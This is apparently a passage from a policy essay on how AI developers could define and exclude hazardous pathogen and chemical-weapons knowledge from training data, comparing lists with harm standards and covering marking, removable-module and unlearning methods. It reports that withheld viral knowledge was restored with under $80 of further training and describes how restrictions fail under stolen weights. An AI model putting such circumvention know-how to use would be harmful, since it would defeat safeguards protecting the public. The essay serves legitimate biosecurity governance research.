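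President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Its definition of such research covers work on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the work could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. The definition names no specific agents. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement.

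### The trouble with "reasonably anticipated"

Much of this policy depended on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which required reviewers to forecast the result of an experiment nobody had done. The Department of Health and Human Services used the phrase in a 2017 framework for deciding whether to fund research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, complained that the department had set no standard for its meaning, so reviewers could interpret it subjectively and inconsistently.

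Under the 2024 policy, an outcome is reasonably anticipated if people with the relevant expertise would expect it "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

This narrows the disagreement but does not end it. Suppose two reviewers use the same definition and agree that a project has a 5 per cent chance of producing a more transmissible virus. A reviewer who regards anything above 1 per cent as non-trivial will send the project for further review, while one who draws the line at 10 per cent will not. In practice they would probably also disagree about the probability.

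The executive order's wording, "seek or achieve", relies less on forecasts because it covers results that scientists intend or have already produced. But it covers an unintended dangerous result only once that result exists, which is late.

Bloomfield and colleagues use "reasonably anticipated" to define their own data levels, so they face the same problem. Their reviewers would have to forecast what a model will learn from a dataset. A committee that reviews experiments can't safely check its forecast by having somebody try the experiment, but a developer can check a forecast about data fairly safely by training one model with the data and another without, then comparing what the two can do. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of this kind.

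### From a written constitution to a classifier

One way to deal with inconsistent reviewers is to have the same program make every decision. This usually starts with a constitution, which has to describe harmless content as carefully as harmful content, because the hard cases are harmless documents that resemble dangerous ones. A constitution for chemical weapons might classify the history of arms control and ordinary laboratory safety as harmless.

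Prompting a large model with the constitution takes too much compute for a whole corpus. The practical way to apply it is to have a language model write many labelled examples of both kinds of content, then train a small classifier on them. The classifier learns whatever patterns separate the two sets of examples, without using the constitution itself, and then scores unlabelled documents.

The standard's meaning can therefore change at several points. The constitution may be vague, the examples may not reflect it well, and the classifier may learn a shortcut, such as reacting to technical vocabulary. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated some with a language model. The harmless documents answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones answered questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. Real web pages are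 rarely written as answers to exam questions, so a classifier could do well on this test but worse on a real corpus.

A large model prompted with the constitution scored best on the generated documents, but adding that model to the filter made the filter less effective. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents may differ too much from the generated ones, or that harm may be too nuanced to specify by simple prompting, whereas a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that the prompt leaves out.

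If the second explanation is right, the written constitution contains only part of the definition, and the examples supply the rest. If a developer published only the constitution, outsiders could not work out how the filter treats borderline documents. Two developers could also start from the same constitution and end up with classifiers that label the same document differently.

A classifier still answers part of the complaint about reviewers. It gives the same document the same score every time, and its threshold is a number, so nobody has to interpret "non-trivial". A developer can also correct it by revising the constitution, generating new examples and retraining. However, it will repeat any error on every similar document in the corpus.

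### Predicting danger from a genetic sequence

A harm standard is easier to apply to prose than to some other kinds of training data, because authors usually explain what they are describing. A genetic sequence itself contains no explanation, so anyone applying the standard to it has to predict what the organism or protein it encodes would do.

In its 2010 report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, the US National Research Council examined whether the government could identify dangerous agents by predicting their properties from their genetic sequence, instead of relying on a list of names. The committee concluded that this was not possible and would not be in the near future. Whether an organism causes disease depends on many genes acting together, the host and the environment, so nobody could predict its danger from the sequence.

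The committee proposed a more modest use of sequences, to decide whether a given sequence belongs to an agent already on the list. This would make the list more precise without replacing it, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA have long relied on similar comparisons. In 2010, then, no expert or program could have applied a harm standard to sequence data, however well the standard was worded.

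Prediction has improved since then. Bloomfield and colleagues point to several models that predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus replicates and spreads, from sequence data alone. Some of these researchers were also involved in an experiment to further train Evo 2, the genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. After training on viruses that infect humans, the model got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

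These results weaken the 2010 conclusion but don't overturn it. They concern particular properties of viruses and, in the COVID-19 case, an exceptionally well-studied virus. They fall far short of showing that danger can be recognised in an unfamiliar sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues still assume that transmissibility and virulence are hard to predict from genetic information alone, so they generally put data that link sequences to measured effects in higher levels than bare sequences. They acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models learned to generalise from sequences alone.

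Such a revision would probably tighten restrictions. If a model can work out what a virus does from its sequence, bare sequences become more hazardous as training data. The same ability would make it possible to filter sequences by harm, but to build that filter, a developer would need a model with one of the abilities the filter is supposed to keep out of models.

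## The case for using a list and a standard together

A list misses hazards that nobody has named, and a harm standard leaves people arguing about cases that specialists settled long ago. People who draft laws often use both, writing a general standard to define what the law covers and attaching a list to settle the most common or most serious cases.

Kaplow's reasoning about cost supports using both, because a drafter can list the frequent cases and leave the rare ones to the standard. A list also helps people interpret the standard. If a law covers "dangerous pathogens, such as the smallpox virus", nobody can reasonably apply it to the common cold.

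Much depends on how the rules treat something that meets the standard but isn't on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention is unusually clear on this point.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention uses both

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997, defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities held fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. This definition, known as the general purpose criterion, doesn't depend on a list, so it also covers any new poison that someone invents to kill people.

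The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which serve a different purpose. They determine what governments must routinely declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses, and most of the duties for these chemicals apply only above set quantities. Inspectors need these lists because they can't visit every site that holds something toxic.

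The use of a chemical missing from the schedules can still break the treaty, because the criterion bans any toxic chemical that someone holds or uses as a poison. On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent from the group known as Novichok. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after coming into contact with the same agent. The attack broke the treaty even though no schedule named these agents at the time.

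The gap in the schedules affected monitoring. A country that held the agents as weapons had to declare them whatever the schedules contained. But a country that claimed to hold them for research did not face the limits and declarations that come with Schedule 1. On 27 November 2019 the treaty's members adopted two decisions that added the agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had changed the schedules. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They closed the gap in monitoring, but the attack had already been illegal without them.

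Some omissions are deliberate. Chlorine is on no schedule because industry uses so much of it that listing it would overwhelm the inspectorate with declarations from ordinary businesses, but the criterion still bans its use as a weapon. In January 2023 the inspectorate's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018.

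The criterion is of little use for filtering training data, because a developer can't know what a web document's future readers intend. Dividing the work between a list and a standard might be more useful. A developer could remove documents according to a harm standard and use a list to decide which subjects get the most careful checking, for instance by a specialist. Subjects missing from the list would get less scrutiny, but the standard would still apply to them.

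### Catch-all controls on exports

Export law combines the two methods differently. In the United States, an exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which sets out which products need a licence for which destinations. Most products are not on the list, and companies can usually export them freely. But since the early 1990s, catch-all rules have required a licence for unlisted products if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for chemical or biological weapons, or for certain nuclear or missile work. An ordinary pump can need a licence if it is going to a weapons plant. Exporters count as knowing if they are aware that such a use is highly probable, and they can't protect themselves by deliberately not asking.

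Exporters often know little about a foreign buyer, and governments may have intelligence that they can't publish. The Commerce Department can therefore tell a company that a particular export needs a licence even though the product isn't on the list. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. An official may give the notice orally, but the department must confirm it in writing within two working days. The department can also notify all exporters at once by amending the regulations. A company that has received no notice still needs a licence if it knows about the dangerous use.

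The European Union has a similar system under a 2021 regulation. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the national authority has told the exporter that the item may be intended for such weapons. If the exporter is aware of a dangerous use but has not heard from the authority, it must report the use, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. National governments can extend this duty to exporters who only have grounds to suspect a dangerous use.

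These notices can fill a gap while officials write a new entry. In August 2022 the US government informed the chip designer NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell two of its most powerful AI chips to China, citing a risk of military use. In October the government added entries for such chips to the control list, so other companies could check whether they needed a licence too. But the August notice had meant that NVIDIA could no longer rely on the list alone. A catch-all covers some items that the list misses, but it makes the list a less certain guide to what is restricted.

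Like the treaty's criterion, a catch-all depends on facts about people, in this case the buyer and the buyer's plans. A developer assembling a corpus has no buyer to investigate. But a government that learned of a dangerous dataset could still use private notice to ask developers to leave it out without advertising it on a public list, though outsiders could not then check what the government had asked for.

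### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into levels by what an AI system could learn from the data, rather than by intention. Each restricted level begins with a standard, which covers data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" certain things, and then gives examples.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
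|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users only |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approved uses only, in a secure environment |
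| BDL-4 | What makes variants of likely pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

These restrictions would apply before any developer's filter, because they limit who can obtain the data. Most developers would never have the material. At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they run their code on the data there and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already use patient records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, however, that training large models in such an environment might need special computing clusters.

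They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the detailed rules, such as which virus families and traits each level covers, and how much data. It would revisit the rules regularly because both AI and the collection of pathogen data are advancing quickly.

The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, while the Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right to appeal draw on scientists' complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Its committees can take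 months to decide who may use human genetic data, and their decisions are hard or impossible to appeal. The rules would also apply to privately funded scientists, whom US policies on dual-use research have generally not covered.

The rules would cover only newly created data, which is a large limitation because so much is already public. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, points out that the select agent rules govern physical possession of the listed agents, not access to their genetic sequences, many of which anyone can download from public databases such as GenBank. The proposal would leave those sequences public. But nobody can recall data that people have already copied, and the authors expect the data most useful for dangerous purposes to be measurements of what particular variants do, which are expensive to produce.

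### A vague standard with a promise of precision

Bloomfield and colleagues use the phrase "reasonably anticipated" to define their four restricted levels, but they criticise US research policy for using the same phrase. The policy asks scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as a vague and uncertain standard that the government has at times given to non-experts.

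They answer that the phrase is only a starting point, and that technical documents based on experiments would later make it precise. This division of work is reasonable, because a board of specialists with time and test results should forecast better than a local committee with neither. It also changes the kind of regime they are proposing, because if the documents succeed, scientists will apply a list and only the Board will apply the standard. That is close to how the US government handles select agents.

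The proposal is less clear about data that meet the standard but do not appear in the documents. It introduces its examples with "may include", so they are evidently incomplete. Yet it defines BDL-0 as all data types other than those "named below", which suggests that an unnamed type is unrestricted. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a weapon is never legal just because it is unlisted. A law based on the data levels would need an equally explicit rule, or scientists and committees would probably treat the documents as complete.

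Choosing what a list should name is also difficult. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed the challenge of classifying data by capability rather than by pathogen.

### How people have received the proposal

More than 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI that predates the framework, as Bloomfield, Black and colleagues explain in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a companion article in *Science*. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* incorrectly reported in February 2026 that they had endorsed the framework itself. Support for the general idea is therefore fairly broad, but the endorsements don't show that 100 scientists agree with these particular levels. In the same Axios report, Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, argued that developers need expert guidance because some of them now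 make their "best guess" and voluntarily leave out viral data.

One sympathetic critic doubts that the exception for disease outbreaks would work when it was most needed. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a 2026 blog post from the University of Virginia, points out that scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and that within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it bound to human cells. Vaccine designers were using such data before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4, and a panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

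The critic asks for an exception that takes effect quickly, without waiting for a committee. An automatic trigger would be faster, but it could still come too late. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, so an exception tied to that declaration would have begun 20 days after the genome was published. An earlier trigger, such as any unexplained cluster of severe illness, would lift restrictions for many outbreaks that never become serious. Rules usually have this problem, but leaving the decision to a panel would bring back the delay and uncertainty of a standard.

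People also disagree about how broad the controls should be. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or much more. A partial answer comes from an October 2026 experiment by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the data levels. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they trained models on protein sequences with various groups of viruses left out. In a mid-sized model, leaving out some virus families reduced performance on those families but had little effect on others.

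This supports using a list of virus families, because a model did not readily make up for a missing family by learning from the rest. It also means that a family left off the list would be almost unprotected. Further training on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, and most of the relevant protein data are already public. Controls on new data would not prevent this retraining, though they might keep future models from learning things they couldn't learn from today's public data.

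### What Congress has taken up

Pannu (2025) asked a House subcommittee in December to have the White House science office formalise a "thoughtful and targeted framework for biological data controls". No such law existed by late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, found that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate AI in biology.

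In July 2026, the White House published its overdue replacement for the 2024 policy on dangerous biological research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new policy covers plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. But it does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models that could design such agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or other entity of concern. The policy therefore governs laboratory work and mostly does not cover training data.

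The closest match in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), which four senators from both parties sponsored. It would have a national laboratory build a single point of access to biological data, especially data from federally funded research, with "tiered safeguards related to the sensitivity of data". The bill doesn't mention pathogen data, and it doesn't define the tiers, which is the hard part. An advisory board would have eleven members besides its chair, and only one would have to be an expert on biosecurity research.

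Another bill, with almost the opposite emphasis, would direct the government's standards institute to make biological data easier to use in AI models, according to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026). The two aims are compatible, since a scientist could record a dataset's level along with its format. Reuters reports in *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) that OpenAI backs both bills. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

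In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August 2026, Sherwood Randall recommends a federal office for biological data, wider use of access controls based on sensitivity, and more openness from AI developers about the biological data they train on. That openness would help outsiders see whether any definition was having an effect.

### When the combination has both weaknesses

Whether using a list and a standard together reduces errors depends on how they are combined. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 hazardous documents (all numbers here are invented). A list catches 600 of them and a harm standard catches 800, with 500 caught by both. The list also flags 5,000 harmless documents and the standard flags 4,000, with 2,000 flagged by both.

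A developer who removes every document that fails either test catches 900 hazardous documents (600 + 800 − 500) but also removes 7,000 harmless ones, because this rule removes every harmless document that the list or the standard wrongly flags. A developer who removes only documents that fail both tests loses just 2,000 harmless ones but catches only 500 hazardous ones, fewer than either test alone, because this rule misses every hazardous document that either test misses.

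Export law requires a licence for a product that is on the list or is going to a weapons programme. The 2012 US policy on dual-use research covered only work that involved a listed agent and also met a harm standard, so it missed dangerous work on unlisted pathogens such as coronaviruses. The milder filter of O'Brien and colleagues also requires both conditions.

Developers have a financial reason to remove only documents that meet both definitions. With the invented costs used earlier, checking a document against a list costs 0.001, judging it by a standard costs 0.01, and writing both definitions costs 1.1 million. Suppose the list flags 1 per cent of a corpus of ten billion documents. The total is 12.1 million if the developer applies the standard only to the flagged documents, and 110.1 million if the developer removes those documents outright and judges all the others by the standard.

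Governments avoid most of this expense by investigating unlisted cases only when something makes them suspicious, such as a poisoning or intelligence about a buyer. Nothing comparable alerts a developer to one unlisted document among billions, so a filter can use the standard to catch unlisted hazards only if it applies the standard to every document.

Even a well-designed combination can weaken over time if people check the list and neglect the standard. Looking something up is quicker than judging it, and an official who follows the list is unlikely to be blamed for a hazard that wasn't on it. Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist in chemical disarmament, warned for years that governments were neglecting the general purpose criterion in favour of the schedules. The same could happen to the data levels if scientists rely on the Board's simple tool and never ask whether unlisted data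 might be dangerous. People would then miss unlisted hazards, as they would with a list alone, and officials could still invoke the standard unexpectedly.

The best protection is to make somebody responsible for unlisted cases. Export officials have this job when they send notices, and the Pathogen Data Board could have it if Congress told it to look beyond its own documents. A developer might use a classifier for this job, but its training examples would have to include unlisted subjects. If they all came from the list, the classifier would probably learn to recognise those subjects and little else.

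## The case against excluding content by either method

Whether a developer uses a list, a harm standard or both, the result is that documents disappear from the corpus. Some researchers doubt that this is the right remedy, and if they are correct, the choice of definition matters less than it seems. Removal may miss hazards that no single document contains, and it takes knowledge away from people who need it. A developer might do better to keep the knowledge and restrict its use. (The objection that removal is censorship is a separate one.)

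### Danger spread across harmless documents

A filter assesses one document at a time, but several documents that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose one paper describes half of a procedure, another describes the other half, and a third mentions that the two are related. None of them would help an attacker much by itself, so a filter that applies a harm standard would keep all three.

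Secrecy law has long dealt with this problem, which lawyers call compilation. A 2009 executive order lets US officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a secret that none of them reveals alone. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist who said he had used no classified sources. The government argued that it could censor even public information if combining the pieces made them dangerous. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material.

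Officials who classify a compilation can leave its pieces public, because the danger is in the finished document. A developer can't do the same, because the corpus already compiles much of what people have published, and the model may put the pieces together during training. The developer would have to decide which harmless-looking pieces to remove, and other documents might supply the same pieces anyway.

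### What models can infer from scattered facts

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether models can learn something that no training document states. They further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. In one task, each example gave the distance between a known city and a place labelled only "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example gave the answer, but together they implied that the place was Paris. GPT-3.5 correctly named hidden cities like this one 56 per cent of the time, without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning.

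In another task, models trained on flips of a coin with an 80 per cent chance of heads usually gave that figure a higher probability than models trained on flips of a 70 per cent coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell two such coins apart with 90 per cent confidence, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples.

The models did poorly on some harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both were given, and today's models are far stronger than either.

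These tasks were also easier than inferring a missing hazard, because the models already knew about Paris and only had to connect a label to it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that adding a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity in one direction, can produce the same kind of inference. Pushing a model towards a familiar idea might be enough for it to identify Paris, but seems less likely to make it produce a procedure it has never seen.

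Later experiments tested whether models can combine separate facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They did much better when they could reason step by step, and they could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same document.

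Much larger models still have trouble combining facts they know. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning turned off. The models knew every fact involved, but they correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of questions that required two steps from memory and at most 12 per cent of those that required four or more.

This is only limited reassurance, since leading models normally do reason step by step before they answer. The weakness may also be temporary. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes it to further training, which stores facts in a form suited to stating them as answers but not to working out other facts from them. When the researchers stored new facts in a more usable form, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew.

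A better reason for doubt is that models also make false inferences. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the same mechanism produces both sound inferences and invented ones, because a model associates ideas whether or not one causes the other. A model may therefore fill a gap in its hazardous knowledge with an error, which a user without expertise would struggle to notice.

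Small-scale tests have found that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both get larger, which is evidence against the idea that models can easily infer whatever a filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues compared protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. As size increased, models trained without viral proteins improved only about 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, although the margin of error was wide. On other proteins they improved 99 per cent as much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and neither test let a model reason in steps, so a frontier model could still infer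 more of what was removed.

Scattered facts are a bigger problem for a harm standard than for a broad list. A list that names a whole subject, such as virology, removes every piece of it, however little each one contributes to harm. Anyone worried that scattered facts could be compiled into something dangerous therefore has a reason to prefer broad lists, but broad lists also remove the largest amount of useful knowledge.

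### Knowledge that doctors and defenders need

Doctors need to know how a toxin harms a patient, and security engineers need to know how attacks work in order to stop them. A filter that removes this knowledge removes it for everyone who uses the model, including these professionals.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, make a detailed version of this objection for biological data in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It is difficult to work out which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. The report therefore concludes that nobody can identify in advance a few data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting what makes a virus more virulent but still let it predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main option left is to exclude "large swaths of data". According to the report,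 this would probably hinder research and is impractical, since the best models depend on enormous amounts of general data.

If they are right, better wording of either definition won't help. Neither a list of viruses nor a harm standard based on virulence identifies the data points that give a model the dangerous ability. The National Academies recommend almost the opposite of exclusion, asking federal agencies to fund public, AI-ready biological datasets and to keep careful records of where the data came from.

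The National Academies also discuss a compromise already used by All of Us, a health research programme run by the National Institutes of Health. It lets approved scientists analyse sensitive records inside a secure environment, where they can build a model but can't take it out. The National Academies doubt that this would suit the various kinds of biological data used to train AI, although they note that the whole process, from data to finished tool, could stay inside such an environment if necessary. Bloomfield and colleagues would rely on similar environments for their two highest data levels, so a ban on taking models out could be a serious obstacle to their proposal.

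The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it tested the effect of excluding a large body of data. Leaving all viral proteins out of training barely changed how well the models predicted other proteins, and the two largest models improved slightly at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other. Excluding one field therefore need not make a model worse at the rest of biology.

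But the same experiment supports the National Academies on precision. In the largest model, a single family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. For some other families, the model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as if nothing had been removed. The researchers had excluded all viruses, and they could not have predicted from that rule where the losses would fall. Scientists who work on viruses, including those who design vaccines, would also lose a useful tool.

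The National Academies' argument applies less well to text, which is easier to judge by its content than biological data is. And if only a few specialists need the removed knowledge, a developer could give them a separate model that has it. But Roland and colleagues point out that providing different models takes a separate training run for each combination of permitted subjects, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. This expense is one reason to look for ways to keep the knowledge in a single model and control who can use it.

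### Marking hazardous knowledge instead of removing it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose a method called Token Inoculation. They take a finished model and train it further on biology text, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then train it on hazardous questions, teaching it to predict the answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company that serves the model never supplies the marker to ordinary users, so the model refuses their hazardous questions.

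Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned about the hazardous content it refuses. A model that has learned only to refuse tends to reject harmless questions that resemble hazardous ones. The researchers compared the methods on a 14-billion-parameter model, using WMDP-Bio to measure hazardous knowledge and a broad set of ordinary exam questions to measure useful knowledge.

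| Method | Hazardous questions correct | Ordinary questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the hazardous questions. Token Inoculation scores lower because a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer.

Token Inoculation has only a small lead over RMU in this table, but the two behave differently when they have to write out an answer. The inoculated model refused 88 per cent of hazardous questions, while the RMU model refused almost none and mostly gave wrong answers. Wrong answers can still contain dangerous details, and the language models that graded the responses found such details in 13.8 per cent of RMU's and 6.9 per cent of Token Inoculation's. The inoculated model also refused 30 per cent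 of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48 per cent for refusal training alone.

Token Inoculation still needs a definition of hazardous content. Lee and colleagues score each sentence by how closely it resembles two sets of keywords, then mark those above a threshold. In the main experiment, this marked about 40 per cent of the sentences in their biology texts. Marking fewer sentences left more hazardous answers available, while marking more made the model worse at ordinary virology. The developer therefore has to choose a boundary, much as they would with a filter, and changing it means marking the text again and retraining the model.

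### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Another approach is to store hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small share of the parameters for the subject they want to remove. Training on text labelled as belonging to that subject changes only those parameters. After training, the researchers set them to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned about the subject. They tested this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text, but it needed about 5 per cent more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general level.

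Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. A virology text always trains the virology module and only sometimes trains the rest of the model. They built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering out the texts would have. One training run produced a model that could be used with any of 16 combinations of the subjects. A hospital laboratory could then use a version with virology while the public used one without it.

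Nobody has shown that GRAM works in a leading model. Anthropic, one of the organisations involved in the research, describes the results as preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither modules nor filters can separate them cleanly.

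### Why the exact boundary would matter less

Mislabelled documents do less damage when part of the model is reserved for the hazardous subject. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. With a reserved part, training on labelled examples first makes that part good at the subject. Most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled documents then tends to go into the same part, which the developer later deletes.

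Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text escapes the reserved part of a model. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. With a filter the figure would be 100 per cent, because the model would train normally on all the text the filter missed. Even at a rate of 2 per cent, 50 missed documents would teach the model only about as much as an ordinary model would learn from one.

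Roland and colleagues found that GRAM had a smaller but still substantial advantage over filtering on realistic text when half of the training data had no labels. The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that was 85 per cent of the way through its training, while the GRAM model did as well as one that was 60 per cent of the way through.

The opposite mistake, labeling a harmless paper as hazardous, also does less harm with a module. A filter discards the paper, whereas a module keeps its benefits for trusted users, though not for the public. A developer could therefore tolerate more disagreement about borderline documents, whether the disagreement came from a crude list or a vague standard.

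However, the unlabelled texts in these experiments covered the same subjects as the labelled ones. If a definition omits a whole kind of hazard, there may be no labelled examples to draw knowledge of that hazard into a module, and the knowledge will probably spread through the rest of the model. GRAM's four modules are a short list of subjects. A developer who uses such a method can be less exact about the boundaries of each subject but still has to decide which subjects to include.

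### When the restriction fails

Hazardous knowledge that a developer leaves in a model can get out. Token Inoculation leaves it in, and Lee and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect against someone who has the model's parameters. The method therefore can't by itself protect an open-weight model, or a private model that someone steals.

Modules are safer in this respect, because a developer can delete them before releasing the model, as Roland and colleagues suggest. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, restoring the deleted biology took as much further training as undoing a strict filter, and seven times as much as undoing RMU. But the developer still has the complete version, which a thief could copy or an employee could give to the wrong customer. A developer who filters the data doesn't need to have a complete version, although a filtered model can still use hazardous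 text that someone supplies, or learn the subject through further training.

For open-weight models, some researchers want to go beyond filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, then also trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. The resulting model needed more than 20 times as much further training text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

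## How quickly lists and standards go out of date

Filters, markers and removable modules all depend on a description of hazardous content written before training began. Critics argue that lists go out of date because officials take years to add something dangerous after scientists discover or create it. Until then, people using the list treat it as harmless. A harm standard, which doesn't name hazards one by one, should avoid this problem.

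Government lists give the critics some support. In the cases below, listing a hazard took from about two weeks to more than nine years, and some hazards are still not listed.

| Hazard | Publicly recognised | Listed | What applied meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS virus | 2003 | December 2012 | Import permits and general laboratory safety |
| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | October 2005 | 20 October 2005 | Precautions at the laboratory that rebuilt it |
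| Salisbury nerve agents | March 2018 at the latest | June 2020 | The treaty's ban by purpose |
| Certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses | November 2021 at the latest | 17 November 2021 | No regulation, though funding conditions may have applied |
| Quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools | Early 2020s | On national lists by September 2024, but blocked internationally | Catch-all export controls |
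| Harmful DNA sequences from unlisted organisms | April 2024 at the latest | Planned for October 2026, then overtaken by a new policy | Mostly voluntary screening |
| Mirror bacteria | December 2024 | No known listing | Voluntary restraint |

### Slow and fast additions to the select agent list

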